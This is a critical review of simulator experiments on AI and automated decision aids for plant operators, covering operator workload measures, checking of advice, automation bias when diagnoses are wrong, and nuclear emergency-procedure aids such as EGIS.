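Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend using AI suggestions when operators cannot use the procedures effectively, for example because time is short. When there is time, they want operators to work through the procedures and gain a deeper understanding. Amazu and colleagues propose encouraging this by not showing the suggestions immediately, so that operators rely on their own judgement first and open the advice only if they need it. Some participants already did this, turning to the AI when they realised they could not finish the procedure in time.

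The experiment did not test this recommendation. The suggestion group had the box throughout, and the researchers did not assign anyone to use it only under time pressure. The participants who chose to do so may have differed from the rest in other ways. The researchers also did not vary the time available for the same fault. The cooling fault came closest to an overloaded situation, and there the suggestions did not significantly improve speed or survival time. Mietkiewicz and colleagues report one set of SPAM results for all the scenarios together, so we can't tell from their paper whether awareness fell more when participants were busy.

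Hiding the suggestions until operators ask for them could also remove their main benefit, the head start in the tank scenarios. Operators would first have to notice that something was wrong, and by then most of the head start may be gone.

Operators also find it hard to judge how much time they have until they have diagnosed the fault. A slow fall in pressure may leave ten minutes for reading, or it may be the start of a complete loss of nitrogen. Mietkiewicz and colleagues point out that their model can estimate when an event will happen and how close the plant is to an alarm, so the AI could help operators judge the time without revealing the diagnosis. The box could begin with a warning such as "Nitrogen flow does not match the valve setting; low-pressure alarm expected in about four minutes", and show the recommended actions only on request or when time is running out.

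Researchers could test the recommendation by giving one group a nitrogen failure with a nearly full tank, where pressure falls quickly, and another group the same failure with an emptier tank, where it falls more slowly. Half of each group would see the advice immediately, and half would get the warning first. If the recommendation is right, immediate advice should produce better recoveries when pressure falls quickly, while the warning should produce better understanding and equally good recoveries when it falls slowly. Everyone would answer the same questions about the plant and then handle a related fault without the suggestion box.

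## Did the suggestions reduce workload?

The suggestion group had lower frustration ratings than the procedure group, but its overall workload scores were not significantly lower. The papers' broader claims of reduced workload are based mostly on the frustration ratings and on physiological measurements that are hard to interpret.

### Six ratings and one score

After each run, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which consists of six ratings, typically from 1 (low) to 7 (high) in this experiment. The table shows ratings an invented participant might give with only the procedure panel, and with the suggestion box if the box halved frustration and changed nothing else.

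| Rating | What the participant judges | Panel only | Panel and box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, remembering | 5 | 5 |
| Physical demand | Clicking, typing, moving | 2 | 2 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure | 5 | 5 |
| Performance | How well the run went (high = badly) | 3 | 3 |
| Effort | How hard they had to work | 5 | 5 |
| Frustration | Irritation, stress, discouragement | 4 | 2 |
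| Average | | 4.0 | 3.7 |

The overall index is the average of the ratings. Halving frustration lowers it by only a third of a point, so a real improvement in one rating can easily go unnoticed in the index. Opposite changes can also cancel out, for example if the box eases time pressure but requires more thought.

The performance scale may have introduced error. On the standard form, a high performance rating means poor performance, so a high rating on any of the six scales raises the workload score. Amazu and colleagues say they followed the standard form with small wording changes, but their dataset description labels every scale simply from low to high. Anyone who took 7 to mean good performance would have raised their workload score by rating themselves well.

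The papers also give two formulas for the index. Mietkiewicz and colleagues, Abbas and colleagues and the dataset description use the plain average, while *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* takes the square root of the average, as it does for the SPAM scores. The choice of formula can change which of two groups scores higher on average. If two people in one group score 4 and 4, and two in another score 2 and 6.5, the second group's average is higher (4.25 against 4). With square roots, the first group's is slightly higher (2.00 against 1.98). The groups' scores were close enough for this to matter in principle, though it could hardly create a large difference.

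Participants also answered the question "How complex did you perceive the task to be?" on a scale from 1 to 5. The papers call this rating "task load". It is a judgement of the event, whereas NASA-TLX mostly measures what the event demanded of the person. Someone with a clear recommendation might still call the nitrogen failure complex but find it easy to deal with.

### Less frustration, similar scores otherwise

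Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared the ratings of 23 people in the procedure group and 25 in the suggestion group:

| Rating | p (t-test) | p (rank-sum test) |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Physical demand | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Temporal demand | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Performance | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Effort | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Frustration | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Overall index | 0.59 | 0.21 |

Only frustration differed significantly, and the evidence for that difference is modest. If the suggestions had no effect and the six ratings were independent, at least one would reach p = 0.04 or lower about 22% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction for six ratings, the threshold is 0.008, and the difference in frustration is not significant under either test. A reduction is still plausible, given the flaws in the written procedures.

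The same paper describes these results in two incompatible ways. Its results section describes overall workload as "uniform across both groups", but its discussion cites frustration and heart rate as evidence of "a noticeable reduction in workload". The drop in frustration is worth reporting because frustration is one part of workload, but the other five parts and the total do not clearly support the wider claim.

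Abbas and colleagues also report reduced workload. On average, the suggestion group had a lower NASA-TLX index and rated the task as less complex, but they showed these averages on a radar plot without testing either difference for significance. Mietkiewicz and colleagues studied mostly the same people, so the lower index is probably the same small difference that they found to be non-significant.

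### Why similar scores don't show equal workload

The results don't show that the box made no difference, either. If the t-test used one average per person, a p-value of 0.59 corresponds to a standardised difference of about 0.16, presumably in the suggestion group's favour. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 0.74 in that group's favour to 0.42 against it. The results are therefore compatible with a fairly large reduction in workload, no change, or a moderate increase.

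To show that workload was practically equal, researchers would first have to decide how large a difference would matter. If they chose half a standard deviation, they would need about 70 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a difference that large in either direction, even if the box had no effect. The experiment had about a third as many people per group.

### A lower pulse, but from the start

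The watch data offer at most weak support for the claim that the suggestions reduced workload. Mietkiewicz and colleagues had usable readings from 14 people in the procedure group and 17 in the suggestion group. The suggestion group had a lower pulse, but the difference was borderline in Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal spread (p = 0.05), and not significant in the rank-sum test (p = 0.09). Neither skin temperature nor skin conductance differed significantly between the groups.

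Mietkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that this analysis did not account for differences between individuals. Suppose one participant's pulse rises from 60 at rest to 72 during the fault, and another's rises from 80 to 84. The second participant has the higher pulse during the fault but reacted much less to it. In groups this small, a few people with naturally slow pulses can produce a gap between the groups that is unrelated to the suggestions.

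In *Physiological Impact Assessment*, Mietkiewicz and colleagues later adjusted for baseline readings:

| Measure | Without baselines | With baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse | p = 0.05 (Welch), 0.09 (rank-sum) | p = 0.148 |
| Skin temperature | p = 0.13 (t-test), 0.10 (rank-sum) | p = 0.633 |
| Skin conductance | p = 0.17 (t-test), 0.21 (rank-sum) | p = 0.288, 0.468 and 0.375 in the three scenarios |
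| Pupil diameter | Not included | p = 0.003 |

The pulse averages in the later paper make the effect look larger than it was. They carry the label "adjusted" and lie 7 to 9 beats per minute apart, but the paper's own test implies a much smaller gap. For 14 and 17 people with three runs each, the adjusted difference is roughly

√(56.63 × (1/42 + 1/51)) ≈ 1.6 beats per minute

where 56.63 is the variation that the test attributes to the group, and 42 and 51 are the numbers of runs. The printed averages are probably the unadjusted ones. In that case, most of the suggestion group's lower pulse was already there in the baseline readings.

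Even a clear difference in heart rate would not have been clear evidence of a difference in workload, because heart rate also responds to nerves, emotion, movement and talking, and participants had to answer questions aloud during each run. Abbas and colleagues found that people who trusted the AI more tended to have a lower heart rate, but they may have been calmer without having less to do.

The other watch measurements were mixed. In the comparison by Abbas and colleagues, the suggestion group had a lower pulse but higher skin conductance, which usually accompanies arousal. They suggest that decreased activity in the parasympathetic nervous system could explain this combination. But that system slows the heart, so less activity should mean a faster pulse. The differences are also so uncertain that they may not be real.

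### Narrower pupils

Pupil diameter is the best evidence for reduced workload. After adjusting for baseline, the suggestion group's pupils were significantly narrower. The adjusted difference, calculated as for pulse, was about 0.1 mm, in pupils averaging roughly 3.5 mm.

The p-value of 0.003 is probably too small, because the analysis appears to treat each person's three runs as if they came from three people. At the other extreme, if the three runs contained no more information than one, the p-value would be about 0.09. The true value should lie between the two, so the difference may well be real.

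The cause of the suggestion group's narrower pupils is less clear. Pupils also narrow in brighter light, and the suggestion box changed where people looked. Heat maps from Abbas and colleagues show that the group looked more at the box than at the procedures during the critical alarm. If that part of the screen was brighter, their pupils would have narrowed regardless of workload.

Timing is a more serious problem. The researchers measured pupils in the critical-alarm window and used the window before it as the baseline. In the tank scenarios, the box warned people early, so many in the suggestion group had already begun reading and acting during their baseline, while the procedure group was still watching a plant that looked normal. By the time the alarm sounded, the procedure group was starting its diagnosis and the suggestion group may have been waiting for the pressure to recover. Narrower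 pupils at that point could mean that the box moved mental effort earlier without necessarily reducing it. Comparing the groups over the whole period from fault to recovery, with a baseline from before the fault, would show whether the box reduced the effort or only moved it.

Narrow pupils can be a sign of low engagement as well as of an easier job. Abbas and colleagues found that people who strayed further from the AI's recommended settings tended to have narrower pupils, and suggest that this reflects reduced arousal.

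### Workload in the alarm flood

Abbas and colleagues report that the suggestion group's NASA-TLX index rose during the alarm flood. The four participants they examined individually also rated the task as more complex.

One would expect this rise in a harder run, with or without AI. Abbas and colleagues discuss it only for the suggestion group and do not test whether it was larger there than in the procedure group. The cooling fault also came last, when everyone was more tired. Because participants filled in the questionnaire once per run, the rating covers the whole cooling scenario, including the quiet minutes before the alarms.

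The body measurements do not show that the box helped more, or less, as the scenarios got harder. Skin conductance, as a multiple of its level during the breaks, was lower in the suggestion group in both tank scenarios but higher with the cooling fault (1.35 against 1.1). None of these differences was significant. The difference between the groups in pulse or pupil size also did not vary significantly with the scenario (p = 0.837 and 0.849). The abstract of *Physiological Impact Assessment* describes the benefit as greatest "during complex scenarios", but the paper's tests do not support this.

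### The AI as extra work

The suggestion group also rated, from 1 to 5, how much workload the AI added and whether its benefits were worth that workload. Abbas and colleagues report that participants tended to give high ratings for added workload, but do not give the average.

These ratings correlated with faster reactions, fewer alarms and lower skin conductance, which Abbas and colleagues call surprising because those are usually signs of lower workload. One explanation is that the people who used the box most also had the most to read in it, so they may have noticed the extra reading but still acted sooner. Consistent with this, participants with more alarms and higher NASA-TLX scores tended to think that the benefits outweighed the added work. However, the group was small, and the paper examined a great many correlations.

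Participants also could not make the comparison that the question required, because nobody in the suggestion group handled a fault without the box. They knew what the box added, such as a blinking button, but had to imagine how much searching it saved them, so that benefit was easy to overlook.

Comparisons between individual participants are also mixed. One participant who followed the AI's exact settings, which kept changing, reported more workload than another who used the box but paid little attention to the numbers. But a participant who relied on the procedure panel alone, and so had to find and read the procedures, reported more workload than one who followed the settings.

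This may be why frustration fell while mental demand and effort stayed about the same. The box removes much of the irritating search through alarms and procedures for the right page, but it adds the mental work of judging whether the advice is right. This is only a plausible guess, because there is just one borderline result to explain.

How much work the box saves also depends on what each person does with it. Suppose an operator with only the panel needs 30 seconds to find the procedure, 60 to read it and 60 to compare it with the tank mimic, or 150 in total. Reading the box takes 15 seconds:

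| What the operator does | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Panel and mimic, no box | 150 |
| Box only | 15 |
| Box, then mimic | 75 |
| Box, then panel and mimic | 165 |

If the suggestion group were split evenly among the last three, it would average 85 seconds and appear to have saved nearly half the work. But the people who checked most thoroughly would have done more work than with the panel alone, and more still if the two sources seemed to disagree.

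## Do operators check the advice, and what happens when it is wrong?

Some participants in the formaldehyde plant experiment compared the suggestion box with the procedures, while others hardly looked at the procedures. The experiment can't show whether this checking mattered, because the researchers never deliberately gave anyone wrong advice. In experiments with a simulated spacecraft life-support system, researchers did deliberately give wrong diagnoses, and between a fifth and three quarters of participants acted on the first one they received.

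### Box, panel or both

Abbas and colleagues mapped where individual members of the suggestion group looked during the critical alarm and found four patterns. Some people looked only at the box, some concentrated on the box and its exact settings, and some used only the procedure panel. Others looked at both the box and the panel, which the researchers interpret as checking one against the other.

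That interpretation is uncertain because a gaze map shows total looking time but not the order in which people looked. Someone who reads the advice in the box and then checks it in the panel can produce the same map as someone who gives up on the panel and turns to the box without checking the advice.

Abbas and colleagues also report that people who knew the process industry better tended to prefer the panel, while those who knew it least preferred the box. The evidence they show comes from six selected participants. The one who used only the panel rated their familiarity with the industry at 4 out of 5, the one who used only the box gave a 1, and the other four gave a 3. But the box user scored higher than the panel user on familiarity with control rooms (3 against 2).

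Checking also looks like a bad idea in the comparisons between single participants. One person who used both the box and the panel recovered later, had more alarms and ended with worse consequences than another who relied on the box and its exact settings. Two people can't establish a pattern, but one would expect this result when the advice is right, since checking then takes time and finds no errors. If the diagnosis had been wrong, the person who checked could have done better.

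Participants who thought it important to validate the suggestions against the written procedures opened more mimics and had longer fixations, so they may have checked the suggestions more. Opening the tank mimic is a sensible way to test a diagnosis of low nitrogen flow, but people also open mimics when they are lost.

The ratings of the procedures are weak evidence of which source people relied on. After each run, participants rated how helpful the procedures had been. Amazu and colleagues report no significant difference between the procedure and suggestion groups in any scenario (p = 0.89, 0.50 and 0.58). The paper gives the scale as 1 to 5 in one place and 1 to 7 in another, but the published averages fit a five-point scale better.

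Amazu and colleagues take the suggestion group's high rating in the first scenario as a sign that it relied on the procedures despite having the AI, and the later decline as a sign that it came to rely more on the AI. But ratings fell in all four groups, and only the suggestion group had the AI. From the first scenario to the last, the average rating dropped by 0.52 and 0.85 in the two groups with paper procedures, 0.91 in the procedure group and 1.16 in the suggestion group. Most of the suggestion group's decline must therefore have another cause. Some members of that group also never used the panel, so it is unclear what they were rating.

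### Trust is not the same as reliance

The suggestion group rated its trust in the AI once, after all three runs. People who reacted faster tended to report more trust in the AI, find it more helpful and consider its exact settings more important. Abbas and colleagues report that these correlations remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. However, they say they calculated the p-values with a two-sample t-test, which compares averages and doesn't test correlations, so the strength of the evidence is unclear.

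Trust may have led people to act on the suggestions sooner. It is equally possible that people who acted early came to trust the AI more because they saw the tank recover. Trust ratings before the first run and after each run would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

Operators can trust the AI without relying on it. One participant used only the procedure panel and failed, yet gave the AI a higher trust score than a participant who had followed its advice closely. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the first participant believed the AI's guidance would have led to a better outcome. If so, the score reflects regret more than what the participant did during the run.

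Whether trust helps or does harm depends on how accurate the advice is, so researchers need to compare people's trust scores with how often the advice is right.

### Why the formaldehyde experiment can't measure automation bias

Automation bias can be seen only when advice is wrong, and the formaldehyde plant experiment was designed to give only correct advice. An operator who checked every suggestion and one who followed them all without thinking would both count as accepting correct advice.

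In their scoring, Abbas and colleagues treat the AI agents' settings as "ideally optimal" and call any difference between those settings and the operator's own "AI vs human error". An operator who had a good reason to choose another setting would still score worse.

In the nitrogen-supply scenario, the box accidentally showed a wrong diagnosis for about ten seconds. This was the nearest thing to a test of whether operators check the advice. The simulator's logs might show who acted on the diagnosis, but operators barely had time to read it, let alone check it.

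### A simulator that records checking

AutoCAMS simulates a spacecraft's life-support system, which automatically controls oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. When a valve leaks or a sensor fails, the operator has to identify the fault, order the right repair and control the affected gas by hand for the 60 seconds the repair takes. An automated aid can name the fault and list the necessary actions, much like the suggestion box, but its diagnosis comes with the alarm rather than before it.

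Checking is easy to measure in AutoCAMS because the tank levels, gas flows and trend graphs are hidden. The operator has to click on each one to see it for ten seconds. Researchers can use the log to compare the readings an operator opened before ordering the repair with those needed to confirm the diagnosis.

Three experiments from one group in Berlin used this method with engineering students. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports one with 24 students. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports the other two, with 56 and 88. In all three, the researchers told participants that the aid could fail and warned them to check it.

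| Experiment | People with the aid | Correct diagnoses before the wrong one | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 students | 23 (one excluded) | 11, plus two faults the aid missed | 74% |
| 56 students | 42 | 18 | 43% |
| 88 students, no earlier wrong diagnosis | 44 | 5 or 20 | 20% |
| 88 students, one earlier wrong diagnosis | 44 | 5 or 20 | 5% |

The rates at which people follow wrong advice vary too much to give a single figure. Practice may explain part of the variation, since the 88 students had two practice sessions on separate days and the others had one. The difficulty of the fault may matter too.

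The 56-student experiment is the most useful because 14 participants faced the same fault without the aid. Only one of them got the diagnosis wrong, compared with 18 of the 42 who had the aid. Fisher's exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the aid's wrong diagnosis probably misled people who could otherwise have found the fault themselves.

In the same experiment, people who had the aid identified nearly 100% of faults at the first attempt when its diagnoses were correct, compared with 91% for those without it. They also found the faults faster and reported less workload.

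### Looking without seeing

People who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis had often looked at the evidence against it. In the 56-student experiment, 11 of the 18 who followed it had looked at every reading they needed, and those readings clearly contradicted the aid. The other seven had not looked at them all.

Participants who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the readings didn't fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent about as long as they had when the diagnoses were correct. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing", meaning that the person looks at the readings without taking in the numbers.

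They tested this explanation in the 88-student experiment by stopping the simulation as soon as each person had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asking what they had seen. Eleven people had accepted it:

- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not recall them correctly.
- One had opened them all, recalled the contradiction and followed the aid anyway.

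Three of the four who misremembered said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much lower. The aid's wrong diagnosis implied normal flow, so they seem to have remembered what they expected to find. Of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all their readings.

In the gaze data from the formaldehyde plant, a long look at the tank mimic doesn't establish that the operator noticed a low flow. A log showing that the mimic was open wouldn't establish this either.

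Incomplete checking was more common in Bahner and colleagues' 24-student experiment, where participants opened on average only 60% of the relevant readings. Before the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, the students who would later catch the error had been opening 89% of the relevant readings, while those who would miss it had been opening 49%.

People also checked less when checking was harder. In the 56-student experiment, participants completed 97.6% of the necessary checks when two readings were enough, but 91.1% when they also had to change a control and watch the effect. The drop came mainly from the group whose aid carried out the repair steps itself. They opened the readings but tended to skip the control test.

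The two tank faults in the formaldehyde plant could raise the same difficulty, since an operator may have to set the valve by hand and watch the flow to tell them apart. This kind of check is the easiest to skip, and the box's shortened instructions don't include it.

### When no advice appears

An aid can also fail by giving no warning. Bahner and colleagues included two faults that the aid did not detect, so participants had to notice them by monitoring the system. During training, half the participants had experienced two such misses among ten faults, while the other half had only heard that misses were possible.

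| Participants who overlooked the fault | Told about misses | Experienced misses |
|---|---|---|
| First missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

After experiencing one miss during the test, the first group did almost as well as the second. This is encouraging for training, but it also means a general warning had done little to keep people watching.

The formaldehyde suggestion box could miss an unlisted fault in the same way. Some operators might then take its default advice, to keep monitoring the plant, as a sign that nothing was wrong. The supervisors at Buncefield made a similar mistake when they relied on alarms that could not sound.

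### Working without the aid again

For the last 40 minutes of the 56-student experiment, the researchers took the aid away. After two hours of automated diagnoses, participants were no worse at finding faults themselves than before they had used the aid, and they were faster, probably because of practice.

When controlling the gases by hand, however, people who had carried out the repairs themselves got better at keeping oxygen within its limits from the first block to the last, while those whose aid had carried out the repairs got slightly worse. The difference in trend was significant (p < 0.05).

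On this evidence, the suggestion box should do little harm to operators' control skills, because they still set every valve themselves. They may get worse at choosing exact settings, since an operator who copies "5.6" each time gets less practice in judging how much nitrogen the tank needs. Manzey and colleagues caution that a laboratory session may understate the loss of skill, because skills in a real control room would fade over months or years.

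### Does more automation make errors more likely?

The 56-student experiment compared three versions of the aid. One gave only a diagnosis, one also listed the actions to take, and one carried out the actions after the operator agreed. In these groups, 43%, 50% and 36% of participants, respectively, followed the wrong diagnosis. The differences were not statistically significant, but with 14 people per group, only a very large difference would have been.

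Other experiments have found that wrong aids do more harm when they recommend a response than when they only describe the problem. Manzey and colleagues describe one by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on an aircraft. One aid told them whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and another also recommended a response. Both aids improved decisions when they were right. When they were wrong, decisions were worse than with no aid, especially with the aid that recommended a response. Rovira and colleagues found much the same in a military command task, where wrong advice did most harm when the aid recommended a single best decision.

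In an earlier AutoCAMS study by Lorenz and colleagues, by contrast, participants whose aid acted automatically unless they vetoed it spent more time checking the diagnosis. But they had a fixed period in which to object, so checking during that period did not delay the repair. In the 56-student experiment, agreeing sooner started the repair sooner, and people with the most automated aid checked for less time than those who received only a diagnosis.

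Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments on this question in a meta-analysis, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. According to Johnson's (2025) summary, they found that more automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but worsens situation awareness and recovery from failures. If the same pattern applies to the formaldehyde experiment, it measured mainly the benefits, because the AI never failed during it.

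Researchers disagree about how well such findings apply to a full-scale plant. Jamieson and Skraaning have reservations about using experimental data to predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because they regard the behaviour of such systems as essentially unpredictable. Their objection also applies to AutoCAMS, which has nine possible faults and one operator.

### Training with failures

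Everyone in the AutoCAMS experiments received a warning, but some still followed wrong diagnoses. Experiencing a wrong diagnosis had a larger effect than the warning. In the 88-student experiment, half the participants received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When all participants received one later, 2 of these 44 followed it, compared with 9 of the other 44. The published test gives p < 0.03, while an exact test on the same counts gives about 0.05, so the evidence is good but not overwhelming.

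The early failure also made people check more thoroughly. Those who had met it opened 97.4% of the necessary readings afterwards, compared with 92.0% for the others. Their trust ratings fell sharply and then recovered as the aid gave correct diagnoses, but they went on checking just as thoroughly. This is another reason not to use trust ratings to measure reliance.

A long run of correct advice had less effect than the researchers expected. Five out of 44 people followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones, and six out of 44 did so after five correct ones. This null result may not hold over a working life, because an operator could see hundreds of correct suggestions before the first wrong one, far more than 20 in an afternoon.

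Operators who train with the formaldehyde box would need practice with both a wrong diagnosis and a fault the box doesn't detect, because the two kinds of failure had different effects in experiments. In the 24-student experiment, participants who had experienced missed faults monitored the system more closely but did not check diagnoses more thoroughly, and they followed the wrong diagnosis about as often as the other participants. Bahner and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, in which wrong diagnoses during training led people to check diagnoses more carefully but not to monitor more between alarms.

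Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) conclude in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts as well as novices. The later study of 88 students, which Manzey also worked on, doesn't necessarily contradict this. Experiencing a failure made the error much rarer but didn't eliminate it, and the researchers tested the effect only within a single session.

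### Explanations and confidence displays

An explanation that lists the readings behind the diagnosis could make checking quicker, but the formaldehyde experiment did not test that kind of explanation. Participants who found the AI easier to understand had higher SPAM scores, though the wording of the questions may explain this.

The AutoCAMS results suggest that explanations would help only some people. They would help those who don't know which readings to open, or don't bother, but might do little for the 11 people who had opened everything and still missed the contradiction. Those people might do better if the system asked them to type in the nitrogen flow before accepting the diagnosis, because it is hard to enter a number without reading it. This would add a few seconds even when the suggestion was correct.

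Another option is to show the AI's confidence. The formaldehyde system already calculates probabilities it could display. This might have helped in the nitrogen-supply scenario, where two faults at first looked alike. If the display had shown 55% for one and 45% for the other, the operator would have had a reason to wait or investigate.

The model's probabilities cover only the faults on its list. Suppose, for example, that it gives a control-valve failure a 90% probability and divides the rest among the other listed faults. If there is also a 30% chance that the real fault isn't on the list, the true probability of a control-valve failure is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. The operator would see 90% and have less reason to check, even though checking is most needed when the real fault may not be on the list.

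### How accurate does advice need to be?

Advice that is sometimes wrong can still improve results overall. It depends on how often it is right, how often operators catch its errors, and how well they would do alone. Let *a* be the proportion of correct advice, *c* the proportion of wrong advice that operators catch and replace with the right diagnosis, and *m* their success rate without advice. If operators always accept correct advice, their success rate with it is

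*a* + (1 − *a*) × *c*

and the advice helps when this is greater than *m*.

The next table uses invented numbers. It shows how many of 1,000 abnormal events operators would diagnose correctly with advice, assuming they would get 850 right without it.

| Advice accuracy | Catch 20% of errors | Catch 50% | Catch 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 960 | 975 | 990 |
| 80% | 840 | 900 | 960 |
| 60% | 680 | 800 | 920 |

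Advice that is 80% accurate does slight harm if operators catch a fifth of its errors, but helps considerably if they catch most of them. Advice that is 60% accurate still helps very careful operators, although they would probably lose patience with it.

The accuracy at which advice starts to help is

(*m* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

In the 56-student experiment, people without the aid diagnosed 91% of faults correctly. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 57% of its users rejected it. If everyone who rejected it then found the right fault, the aid would have to be correct about 79% of the time for its users to match the 91%. If only 26% rejected the wrong diagnosis, as in the 24-student experiment, the aid would have to be correct 88% of the time. The aid in the larger experiment was right in 18 of 19 cases, so it helped on average, even though it misled nearly half of its users when it was wrong.

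This calculation counts all wrong diagnoses as equally serious, which they may not be. An operator without advice who can't identify a fault may hesitate or call a supervisor, whereas one who trusts a wrong diagnosis may act on it immediately. Suppose an error caused by advice does five times as much harm as an operator's own error. In the invented example, operators without advice make 150 errors. If the advice is 95% accurate and operators catch 20% of the wrong suggestions, they make 40 errors, but these do as much harm as 200 of their own, so the advice does more harm than good. If they catch half the wrong suggestions, they make 25 errors, which do as much harm as 125 of their own, and the advice helps overall.

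Operators would probably catch fewer wrong diagnoses in a real plant than they did in AutoCAMS, where the readings always contradicted the wrong diagnosis. A faulty sensor in a real plant could mislead both the AI and the operator who opens the mimic to check its diagnosis.

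## Do other simulator studies find the same?

Other simulator studies also find that people respond faster with a working aid, and several report a much larger drop in workload than the formaldehyde plant experiment did. But their comparison groups mostly had paper procedures or an ordinary control room. The gain they measure is therefore really the sum of two:

aid over paper = on-screen procedures over paper + aid over on-screen procedures

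The formaldehyde plant experiment separately measured what AI advice adds to on-screen procedures. The nuclear studies generally report only the total gain, which includes other effects, so a large gain in one of them doesn't mean that AI advice adds much to a good procedure panel.

### Choosing the right procedure

In a nuclear plant, operators facing an abnormal event must first choose which of many abnormal operating procedures to follow. Hsieh (2011) built an aid for this step, described in *A Fault Diagnosis Support System for Identifying Abnormal Operating Procedures*. Hsieh interviewed operators, watched how they handled alarms and listed the symptoms for each procedure. When a fault occurs, the aid compares the plant's symptoms with the list and suggests the most likely procedures. Unlike the formaldehyde suggestion box, it doesn't recommend a control setting, and the operator still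 has to work through the procedure.

Hsieh compared the aid with the diagnosis process that operators originally used. With the aid, decision time fell by about 25% and accuracy rose by about 18%. Participants also missed fewer things and had lower NASA-TLX workload scores. Abbas and colleagues, who summarise the experiment, report that the participants were 32 graduate students who had backgrounds similar to those of new nuclear operators and had passed a qualification test.

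Abbas and colleagues also credit the aid with 25% fewer errors. That figure is probably a mistake, because Hsieh's abstract gives 25% as the saving in time and puts no percentage on the fall in errors. It is also hard to reconcile with the 18% gain in accuracy. If people chose correctly 70% of the time without the aid, a relative increase of 18% would raise accuracy to about 83% and cut errors by 42%, while an increase of 18 percentage points would raise accuracy to 88% and cut errors by 60%. For errors to fall by only 25%, accuracy without the aid would have to be about 58% if the increase is relative, or 28% if it is in percentage points. The figure could still be right if one decision can contain several errors, but the gains in time and accuracy are more reliable.

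### A 95% reduction without any operators

Kang and Lee (2022) designed the Emergency Guidance Intelligent System (EGIS) for the first minutes after a reactor shuts down, when operators check that the safety systems have started and then diagnose the accident. The existing procedure takes operators through these checks in order. EGIS does all the checks at once and shows operators only those that need action. In simulator tests, it cut the number of tasks by more than 95%.

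No people took part in those tests. Kang and Lee counted the devices and instruments that an operator would have to check on the simulator's screens. The existing procedure required 71 checks in every scenario, and EGIS reduced that to between zero and three. In one scenario, the pipe break needed no action from the operator, so the count fell to zero.

The count is a poor measure of how much work a person would save, because it leaves out the existing procedure's diagnostic steps and the work of reading the EGIS display. Kang and Lee caution against comparing EGIS with the procedure by number of tasks alone, because the procedure's checks also help operators understand the state of the plant. The suggestion box may have reduced that understanding in the same way, by leaving out the troubleshooting steps.

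In one scenario, EGIS warned operators about a low tank level that the existing procedure would not have prompted them to check. The tank, which supplies emergency cooling water, had fallen to 38%, just above the level at which its valves close automatically and the supply stops. EGIS showed which safety functions would eventually fail. The warning also counted as zero tasks, because the operator could dismiss it for the time being.

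Kang and Lee next planned to time people on EGIS and on a computer-based version of the same procedure. That experiment would have been the nuclear study most similar to the formaldehyde plant experiment, but the two trials that followed used paper procedures instead.

### Students with EGIS

The earlier trial, *Insights from Human Performance Experiments Integrating Operator Support Systems in Emergency Situations* (Kang and Lee, 2024), divided 17 nuclear engineering students between EGIS and paper procedures. EGIS listed the necessary actions, and after the student completed them, an AI diagnosed the accident.

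| | Paper (9 people) | EGIS (8 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for initial response | 15 min 21 s | 2 min 47 s |
| Omitted tasks | 5 | 1 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 2 | 0 |
| Workload (Modified Cooper-Harper scale) | 5.8 | 1.9 |

The time fell by 82%, far more than in Hsieh's experiment. Much of this must come from the shorter list of things to do, because students with EGIS look only at what has gone wrong, while students with paper have to look at everything.

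Too few errors occurred to show that EGIS made people more accurate. Both wrong diagnoses were in the paper group, which would happen about 26% of the time even if EGIS had no effect. The published omission rates, 2.48% on paper and 0.56% with EGIS, imply roughly 22 tasks per person. If each task is treated as independent, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.2 for the difference.

The workload results differ more clearly from those of the formaldehyde study. The EGIS group had significantly better NASA-TLX ratings for mental demand, performance, effort and frustration, whereas the formaldehyde suggestion group differed only in frustration. This may be because EGIS mostly removed the work of searching and checking on paper, while the formaldehyde comparison group already had a panel that shortened the search.

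The evidence that EGIS improved situation awareness is weaker than Kang and Lee's conclusion suggests. On the SART questionnaire, the groups differed significantly on variability (part of demand) and division of attention (part of supply), neither of which measures understanding. The eye-tracking data showed no significant differences. Participants expected EGIS to make them faster and less burdened but worried that it could reduce their overall awareness.

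### Adding an overview of the plant

Kang, Koo and Lee (2025), in *Development and Initial Evaluation of a Prototype Dynamic Emergency Operating Procedure System*, extended EGIS to the stage of an emergency after diagnosis. Seven graduate students handled a reactor coolant leak in 21 runs: seven with paper, seven with EGIS showing only a list of tasks, and seven with EGIS showing the list plus displays of the plant's systems and safety functions.

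| | Paper | Task list | Task list and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average completion time | 24 min 8 s | 13 min 16 s | 12 min 30 s |
| Workload (Modified Cooper-Harper) | 5.6 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| SART score | 12.9 | 23.3 | 27.7 |
| SACRI score | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Both versions of EGIS did significantly better than paper procedures on time, workload and SART. With seven runs per condition, the usual form of the test that Kang and colleagues used gives a significant result only if two conditions differ by at least about 1.4 standard deviations, so these effects were very large, at least among these students.

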